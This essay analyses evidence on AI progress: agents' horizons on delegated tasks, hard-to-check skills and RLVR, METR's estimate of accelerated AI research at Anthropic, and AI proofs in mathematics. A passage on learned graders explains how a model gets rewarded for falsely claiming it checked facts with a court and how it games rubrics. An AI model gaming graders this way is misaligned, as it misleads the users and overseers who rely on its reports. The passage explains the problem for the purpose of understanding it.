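Agents that fail at more than half of such tasks can still be very useful, because a researcher can discard a failed attempt. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at the daily peak, on average. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. But researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

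### Why delegated work looks harder than benchmarks

Naam argues that forecasters should rely on data like these instead of extending benchmark trends. He points to the gap between horizons on benchmarks and horizons for work at OpenAI and Google. He says the gap is widening because OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trends would imply. By this argument, forecasts that extend those trends, such as the scenario *AI 2027*, date superhuman AI too early.

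The largest ratio he gives for OpenAI is 133. Dividing the extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September by that ratio gives 12 minutes. For Google the ratio is 177, which gives about 9 minutes. If these figures are right, a manager who wants four out of five tasks done without help can delegate only very small jobs.

But the comparison is indirect, and much of the 133-fold gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons and compares these with company data on different tasks. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured corresponds to about five and a half hours at 80% success, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam gets a similar ratio, 33, by comparing the same models on both sides, so a gap of about thirtyfold is easier to defend than the 133-fold one.

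The two sets of hours may also not be comparable. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's figures are based on estimates of human effort. If those estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a three-hour task at OpenAI might take one of METR's newcomers a day. That would explain some of the gap, though a factor of thirty seems too large for familiarity alone to explain.

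Naam's claim about slow growth depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success threshold. Fitting METR's formula to the four percentages in the table, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are very rough because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. The slow growth at 80% matters more to an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but the faster growth at 50% is also relevant to forecasting whether AI can do longer work at all.

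Changes in what researchers delegate could raise or lower the figures. The Rundown AI notes that researchers may have become better at choosing suitable tasks, which would make agents seem to have improved more than they have. Researchers may also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and a quarter of its tasks are hard, so its overall success rate is 65%. A better agent completes 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, so researchers give it hard tasks three-quarters of the time. Its overall rate is 52.5%, even though it is better at both kinds of task.

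A fixed task removes this problem, because the improvement can't come from a change in what people delegate. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the experiment shows how much a newer model helps a person, not what the model can do alone, and running time is among the easiest results to check.

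Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, or to fix a fault without access to the necessary files. If more than a fifth of tasks are like this, no agent can succeed on 80% of them all, however capable it is. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument, and they probably make agents look worse, but they don't seem to explain most of the gap. If a fifth of the tasks in OpenAI's October data were impossible, the same rough fit would give an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes on the rest, compared with 16 minutes on all of them, which is still far below five and a half hours.

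Naam's evidence therefore suggests that an agent working unsupervised in a company can handle only tasks much shorter than its benchmark horizon. It is much weaker evidence that real-world ability is growing slowly.

### Grading AI as a colleague

Epoch AI tests models on its own work, giving every model the same tasks and having people grade the results. The test therefore doesn't depend on the choice of what to delegate or on a conversion into hours. No model passed the November round, in which Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's general index. Models with similar index scores can evidently differ a lot at real work, which is another reason to be careful with Naam's conversion from the index to hours.

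The two models that scored 65% in the October round were Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, from the same two companies. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points in one update, while the score of OpenAI's model didn't change. Anthropic's gain is hard to reconcile with a plateau at the October level. OpenAI's unchanged score suggests that such gains don't follow automatically from progress elsewhere and may depend on what a developer chooses to train.

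A score of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the job is ready to automate, because models may be meeting the easier requirements first, as Hong and colleagues point out. For example, models could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic after seeing many examples of Epoch's style, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read. Someone has to find and fix such faults, which can take up much of the time the AI saved.

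Poor replanning contributed substantially to the November failures. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and chose their own output over better work by people. An agent that can't detect that its draft is worse than the alternative has no reason to change it. More working time or fewer errors per step wouldn't solve that problem.

AI nevertheless now does some of the work. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job, and AI failed every task he gave it, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

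## Skills whose results are hard to check

The models that Epoch AI tried on its own work did worst at tasks involving judgement, and some people expect that weakness to last. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI's recent gains come mainly from RLVR.
2. RLVR needs a check that is quick, cheap and accurate.
3. Many important skills, such as choosing a strategy or judging a manuscript, have no such check.
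4. Little of what a model learns through RLVR carries over to those skills.

The conclusion that skills whose results are hard to check will lag behind mathematics and programming, or level off below expert level, assumes that no other kind of training will improve them fast enough. People seldom state this assumption. A two-year lag would hardly change a forecast for 2040, but a plateau could change it completely.

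### How well the premises hold up

The best evidence that RLVR drove the recent gains is Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results, and separate straight lines for the two groups of models best predicted the later results. But those three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, so the study can't show whether progress sped up elsewhere.

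By the same figures, RLVR can account for at most half to two-thirds of the steady progress that reasoning models made, because models would still have made the other third to a half if they had kept improving at the old rate.

Verifiability is a matter of degree, as Todd argues, so an imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose one way of drafting a report gives a good result 55% of the time and another does so 45% of the time. A perfect grader would pass them at those rates. A grader that is right only 70% of the time, with random errors, would pass them at 52% and 48%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 4, so a developer can still tell the methods apart but needs about six times as many attempts.

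Extra attempts don't help if the grading errors are systematic. If a grader consistently prefers confident reports, the model will learn to sound confident, and more training will strengthen the habit. Extra attempts also don't help much when results are slow to arrive. A company could start a thousand projects at once, but if each takes a year to succeed or fail, the model gets one round of feedback a year.

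The results of many important skills are hard to check, although parts of them are often easy to check. For example, a program can confirm that the cases cited in a legal memo exist, but not that the advice is wise.

The evidence on whether gains carry over is mixed. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the transfer ratio from mathematics to conversation ranged from 0.06 to 0.71 and was lowest for the model most like a commercial chatbot. So the fourth premise is more plausible for today's leading models than for models that have only been pretrained.

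### Being worse and improving slowly

Todd's main reply is that the argument confuses being worse at something with improving at it slowly. A ten-year-old is worse at algebra than her twelve-year-old brother, but she may be learning it just as fast. AI's poor performance at judgement tasks today doesn't show that it will still be poor in 2029. That depends on how fast it improves, and Todd says he can hardly find a kind of task on which AI isn't improving rapidly.

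Todd's most striking example is LMCA, a benchmark made by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. It contains more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models each score the arguments, and the researchers compare their scores. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. Todd reports similar results from a second Redwood test, in which models comment on research notes.

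This is good evidence that models' philosophical judgement is improving. But LMCA tests whether a model can recognise a good argument, which may be much easier than thinking of one. It also measures agreement with experts, who can all make the same mistake. And developers could train a model to predict the expert scores, in which case the improvement might be only weak evidence of better judgement on tasks that have no such scores.

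Todd also cites a test of research taste, the ability to choose promising problems and experiments. A model has to design experiments that improve an outcome, such as another model's performance on a specific task after further training. A model with better taste reaches the same result with less computing power. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. However, the outcome is measurable and the test's designers chose the goal, so the test doesn't cover deciding which goals are worth pursuing, which is much of research taste.

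On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd links the first figure to results labelled version 1 and the second to a separate page, so changes to the tasks or the scoring may explain part of the rise. A modest improvement in the model can also raise the completion rate sharply. For example, if a task counts as complete only when all 40 of its requirements are met, a model that meets each one 90% of the time completes 1.5% of tasks, and one that meets each 95.5% of the time completes 16%.

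The evidence on creative writing comes mostly from readers' preferences. In Text Arena, where people compare the output of two models, ratings of the best models have risen steadily, apart from a brief fall with Claude Opus 4.8. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI text to passages by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. But a quiz passage is too short to test whether a plot holds together over 300 pages, and RLHF trains models to please readers at first sight.

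Sales are a tougher test, since people have to pay. According to Todd, about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. By those figures, such a book earns on average 44% as much as other books. That shows people buy AI text, but the number of AI-assisted books depends on production cost as well as quality.

Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. This concession matters because these are among the skills that people who expect a plateau care about most. He estimates that four more years of existing trends would probably make AI superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks. His examples make it hard to believe that judgement has stopped improving, but they are much weaker evidence that it will keep improving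 to expert level and beyond.

### Ord's lower curve

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a stronger claim than Todd does. It says that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success at open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Ord disputed this in June 2026, arguing that skills outside the areas of fastest progress have improved less and may be following a different curve with a lower plateau.

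Anthropic's examples are compatible with Ord's view because they come from software and AI research. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, with another Claude model judging whether each session had succeeded. That is rapid progress on vaguely described problems, but the results of such work can still be easy to check. For example, an engineer can usually tell whether a program has stopped crashing.

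Anthropic also tested a form of research judgement. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview, a model from five months later, won 64%. With 129 cases, each figure is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the rise between the two models is more informative than either score, and winning 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than a researcher.

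It is very hard to tell from results like these whether Ord is right. Many processes of improvement follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. One common formula is

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the final level, k is the speed and m is the date at which the score reaches half of L. The table gives invented scores for a judgement task, with 100 as expert level. In the lag column, L is 100, k is 0.7 and m is 2027. In the plateau column, L is 60, k is 0.85 and m is late 2025.

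| Year | Lag | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 5 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 |
| 2025 | 20 | 21 |
| 2026 | 33 | 33 |
| 2027 | 50 | 45 |
| 2028 | 67 | 52 |
| 2029 | 80 | 56 |
| 2030 | 89 | 58 |

Until 2026 the columns differ by at most about a point, far less than the error in most benchmarks. A forecaster who fitted a smooth curve to the first four years and extended it could defend either column. By 2028 the difference is about 15 points, which a good test would detect.

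The delay behind mathematics would give an earlier warning of a plateau. Suppose mathematics followed the same path as the lag column, two years ahead. Under the lag hypothesis, the judgement skill reaches every level two years after mathematics did. Under the plateau hypothesis, it reaches 33 two years after mathematics did and 50 about 2.6 years after, and it never reaches 61. So researchers should record when each skill passes a series of fixed levels and see whether the delay grows. They would need tests that stay the same for several years and on which higher scores are still possible, since ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key can make scores level off even while the skill is improving.

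Even a growing delay wouldn't prove that the limit is permanent, because developers might have spent less on the skill when mathematics was more profitable. A developer could test this by paying for much more grading by experts and seeing whether the scores start to rise again.

### Rubrics and learned graders

Developers can already reward work that no program can check. One way is to use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. For a question from a tenant facing eviction, a lawyer might give 5 points for stating the correct notice period, 3 for asking whether there is a written contract and 2 for suggesting free legal help. A language model then decides which criteria each answer meets. An answer that states the right notice period and suggests free legal help, but doesn't ask about a contract, gets 7 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.7.

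The lawyer writes the rubric once, and the grader can apply it to a million answers, but writing it still takes considerable work. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, 262 doctors helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Rubrics work because deciding whether an answer mentions a deadline is much easier than deciding whether it is good advice. Rubrics work less well for a novel or a research proposal, where a list of good features may miss whatever makes the whole succeed.

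A learned grader, such as the reward model in RLHF, doesn't need a list for each request. Developers can also ask a capable language model to compare two answers directly. Either grader can be applied to almost any kind of work, but the model being trained can exploit the grader's mistakes.

Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a legal question. Fifteen are honest and score 0.6. The sixteenth falsely states that the model has confirmed every point with the court, and the grader gives it 1. The average is 0.625, so the false answer is 0.375 above average and each honest one is 0.025 below. Training therefore makes the false answer more likely, even though it appeared only once. A model can also exploit a rubric in cruder ways, such as listing thirty recommendations so that some may match the criteria, or adding dangerous advice that no criterion penalises.

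Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how such gaming grows in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller graders on its choices, and then optimized answers against the smaller graders. The small graders' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the true gain was close to

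d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the grader. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and declines after that. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it peaks at 5 and is back to zero at 10. Larger graders allowed more improvement before the decline.

This limits hard-to-check skills, though the limit rises as graders get better. It also makes LMCA more important, because a model that scored arguments as well as an expert could grade millions of arguments written by other models, and those grades could be used to train the models to write better ones. But LMCA measures how well models grade ordinary arguments. During training, a grader faces arguments that another model has, in effect, optimized to get high scores from it, and it could make errors much more often on those.

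### The route through automated AI research

Even if progress in mathematics doesn't directly improve AI's judgement, AI might still develop better judgement by improving AI research. Todd argues that discovering more efficient learning algorithms is probably itself a verifiable task, so it could happen in as little as a year. Those algorithms could then learn the skills that today's methods learn too slowly.

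Learning from fewer graded attempts matters because expert feedback is expensive. If a model needs 100,000 graded attempts to become good at writing grant proposals, and an expert charges $50 to grade each one, the grading costs $5 million. A method that needed only 1,000 attempts would reduce that to $50,000, and developers could afford to train hundreds of other skills the same way.

For this to work, AI has to be able to do the research, and the research has to produce methods that teach AI judgement as well as they teach it checkable skills. There is considerable evidence that AI can do the research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a small training program, which a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026.

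Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

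*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It notes that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and provide much less evidence about how well AI chooses which ideas to pursue.

#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct test of whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate. METR estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

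When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as the historical rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled in speed, AI would have added 80% of the historical rate and everything else 20%.

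Outsiders can't check the central conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which bear directly on whether AI is helping to find better ways to learn.

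Unreleased models also matter to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in speed, and that this explanation fails only once the internal models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. Anthropic's private figures were also close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly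 be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

The disagreement matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. METR staff agreed with Anthropic in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but they thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

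METR's conclusion refers to "well-specified tasks", a qualification that is important for hard-to-check skills and easy to overlook. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) was more careful, noting that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. METR's assessment strongly suggests that AI is speeding up research that improves performance on such tasks, but it provides hardly any public evidence that this research is producing better ways to learn judgement.

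#### Judgement and computing power as bottlenecks

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". People therefore still set the direction, which limits how much AI can speed up the work but still allows a large speed-up. Suppose human decisions take up 10% of a project's time, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The project then takes 19% of the original time, a speed-up of about five times. However fast AI gets, the speed-up can't exceed ten times until AI also takes over some of the decisions.

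The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck of this kind. He argues that AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will keep doing the work between tasks because it is essential but hard to formalise. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release new versions only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. AI research may differ, since training loss is easier to measure than customer satisfaction.

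Poor judgement can also send fast research in the wrong direction. In ronbodkin's forecasting model, researchers have to predict whether a gain in a small experiment will survive at full scale. They can check that by running the full-scale version, so AI can learn it relatively quickly. They also have to judge whether the measured gain reflects anything of real value, which is slow to confirm and easy to game. Slow improvement in this second kind of judgement delays the model's forecast from 2027 to 2029. An automated laboratory without it could keep improving its scores on tests of learning efficiency with methods that learn puzzles from a few examples but are no better at learning from an editor's comments.

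Computing power could hold research back even if judgement didn't, since someone has to test the ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With computing power fixed, doubling labour, whether human or AI, raises the rate of progress by 46%, and ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. Doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate.

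Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that increase separately cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but training compute does not include the computing power researchers use to test ideas. The split is partly a matter of definition, since Anthropic may have bought the extra machines because AI could use them. The split matters for forecasts because AI labour could grow very quickly, while more computing power requires chips, electricity and money. METR reported no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration, but as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

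If automated research is already finding better ways to learn judgement, models should soon start to improve faster on tests far from programming. Scores on the research-taste test did start rising faster at about the same time as Anthropic's progress sped up, but that test is close to the work Anthropic was automating. On LMCA, which is much further away, Todd reports steady improvement with no acceleration.

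## New scientific results and the choice of research questions

A scientific project can include both work that is easy to check and work that isn't. In 1979 the pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. He and Barry Marshall chose to study whether the bacteria caused disease, at a time when most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and acid. They had to find a way to grow the bacteria, then design and run experiments. In one experiment, Marshall drank a culture and became ill. Their new theory, that infection causes most ulcers, gave other researchers well-defined problems, such as finding which antibiotics cure the infection. AI was most successful in 2026 on problems that someone had already defined.

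### Solving a stated problem

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid motion can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, had been solved before. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

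The Riemann hypothesis, in its simplest form, is that the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of a simple estimate. Up to one million, for example, the estimate is 78,627 and the true count is 78,498. Mathematicians had already proved a version in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, the number of times an expression vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity is hard to find among whole numbers because that would require something like differentiating them.

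In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Levent Alpöge described how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a much simpler setting, and he guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting. Claude then "far outpaced" him. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it suggested chaining together √X transformations called theta lifts, each imitating multiplicity. Alpöge's timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the proof on 16 November, less than six weeks later. Alpöge, an expert, chose the problem and the initial direction, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found that direction alone.

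Famous successes could mislead if AI mostly solves the problems that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved another old problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of villages. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. The best earlier algorithm without random choices was slower by a factor of at most about 4 on any network that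 could physically exist, so the advance is theoretical. The problem was still a major open one, and the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Khanna, Putterman and Song credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three then verified, simplified and clarified the argument. The AI therefore did the part of the work that usually brings a researcher the most credit.

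A list of solved problems leaves out the failures, so it can't give a success rate. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, provide one for theoretical physics. They collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to verify but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The agents could search the web and write programs, but got no hints:

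| Model | Problems solved, with web search | Problems solved, without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Several more of them first appeared wrong because the expert's solutions contained subtle errors, but all of these matched the corrected solutions. Each agent attempted the set only once, so chance could account for small differences between agents. With 49 successes in 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to nearly 100%.

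One problem was to find a property of a black hole model in four dimensions. A published paper had covered the five-dimensional case, and one of its authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Gemini and GLM copied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra and Opus adapted them correctly.

These results show that skill at calculation extends across more specialties than any single physicist covers. They are weaker evidence that training on mathematics produced the skill. The agents did nearly as well without web access, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to models having memorised much of the research literature, probably in pretraining. Developers can also train models directly on physics problems with known answers.

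The grading considered only the final numbers. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 43 problems that change the conditions of a published theory, also examines the derivation, because a correct number can come from an invalid argument. The models' remaining failures on this benchmark involved missing arguments and the structure of the theory, as well as algebra.

### Finding a method

A researcher can solve a stated problem by carefully applying a known method, as in most of *TheoPhysEval*, or by inventing a new method. The results in mathematics and computer science include clear cases of invention.

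On the same day as the spanning tree result, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different. The result concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a b* and *c d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, and the proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme that mathematicians developed to attack a closely related question. Aaronson's first impression was that both proofs compress the calculation in a very unusual way and then apply diagonalization, one of the oldest techniques in the field.

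Moshkovitz had a similar reaction to OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. She had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages quoted on Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), she wrote that the proof uses a completely new code, unlike those specialists had been using, and called it "alien craziness". Models can therefore do more than recombine the methods that experts favour. They can also reach conclusions that experts doubted. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P and NP are different, a central belief in his field, from 97% to 95% after AI disproved a related conjecture.

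People often improve the methods afterwards. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found the first algorithm for a problem about avoiding overloaded links in a network, and the researchers replaced parts of it with simpler ones. The researchers had been discussing the problem with a colleague for a couple of years, so here too people chose the question.

Skill at checkable reasoning has evidently carried over to inventing methods, at least when a proof or a program can confirm that the method works. This is probably near transfer, since both the training and the new problems are mathematical. But many people didn't expect it to reach problems far harder than any with a known answer. Checks still matter a great deal. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that researchers had so far retracted several AI results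 without certificates but none certified in Lean.

### Proofs that nobody understands

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They said AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

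Proving a great theorem and understanding why it is true used to go together, because a person could hardly do the first without the second. Fermat's Last Theorem has almost no direct use, but Andrew Wiles's proof gave mathematicians techniques they have applied to many other questions. If a machine supplies a proof that nobody can follow, mathematicians learn that the theorem is true but may gain no new techniques.

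The Riemann proof came without a readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put the written version at about 60,000 pages, after first joking that it was over 250,000. OpenAI released 372 results in one day in October, and Aaronson reported that almost no human had yet understood any of them. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without help from AI. A valid proof passes a Lean check however long or obscure it is, so training a model against such checks does little to reward clear explanation.

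The best reply is that understanding can come after a proof, and a correct proof is a good place to start. In October, mathematicians worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that one of them called its implications "staggering". AI can also help simplify proofs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that within days of the full proof, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

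This reply makes a convincing case that people can learn from AI proofs, but a weaker one that they will keep up. Aaronson expects people to need years to reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof, and AI may produce hundreds of other results in that time. The number of lines is also a measurable proxy, like a solved problem, and the shortest version of a proof isn't always the clearest. The medallists' objection holds as long as companies compete to solve problems and leave the explaining to others. It would be much weaker if AI became good at explaining mathematics, but explaining is a judgement task, since someone has to decide whether an explanation helps.

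### Designing and running experiments

In laboratory science, even a precise question can take months to answer, and each attempt costs money, so researchers depend much more on picking good hypotheses than a mathematician with an automatic proof checker does. Suppose 2% of plausible drug candidates work and a laboratory can afford to test 20. It has a 33% chance of finding at least one that works. If better judgement in choosing candidates raises the share that work to 10%, the chance rises to 88%. The mathematician could test a thousand candidate proofs and would almost certainly find a valid one, even if only 2% were valid.

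AI does well in laboratories when the goal can be measured as a number and robots can run many tests. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed batches of chemical mixtures for making a protein, using the measurements from each batch to design the next. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the best published method. There was no comparison with a human team using the same robots and budget, so the model's skill is hard to separate from the benefit of running so many tests. People also chose the protein and the goal.

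Yuan Guan, Gary Peltz and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025). They asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes and ranks hypotheses, to suggest drug targets for reducing liver scarring. They tested drugs for three of its suggestions on lab-grown liver tissue, along with two drugs that Peltz had picked. Two of the three drugs based on the AI's suggestions reduced scarring, and neither of Peltz's did. With only five drugs, both successes would fall in the AI's group 30% of the time by chance. Peltz had also told the system which kind of biological mechanism to consider, so it didn't choose the question alone.

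Larger comparisons are rare because they are expensive. To reliably detect a difference between a 20% success rate for AI's hypotheses and a 10% rate for experts', researchers would have to test about 200 of each. At $50,000 per test, this would cost $20 million. If each test took three months and the laboratory could run 20 at once, the tests would take five years, by which time the model would be long out of date. Waiting for results also slows training. Better simulations and more robots would shorten the wait in some fields, but not in those that depend on long-term studies, such as a ten-year study of diet and heart disease.

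### Choosing the question

Even the person who poses a question can misjudge its importance. Riemann made a few attempts to prove his hypothesis in 1859, then put the proof aside because he didn't need it for his immediate purpose. The hypothesis became a central problem only because later mathematicians found that so many other results depended on it.

Mathematics already had a stock of important, precisely stated open problems when AI became able to solve them, whereas physics has fewer. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation before there is any answer to check. They suggest this is one reason AI agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026, despite near-perfect scores on calculations.

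Chandra and colleagues also describe two weaknesses of agents. In their experience, agents aren't good at switching from a problem that proves too hard to an easier one that is still interesting, as a good researcher would. When asked for new problems, agents concentrate on details that people find dull. The team stresses that these are impressions, which it could not measure and which other physicists may not share.

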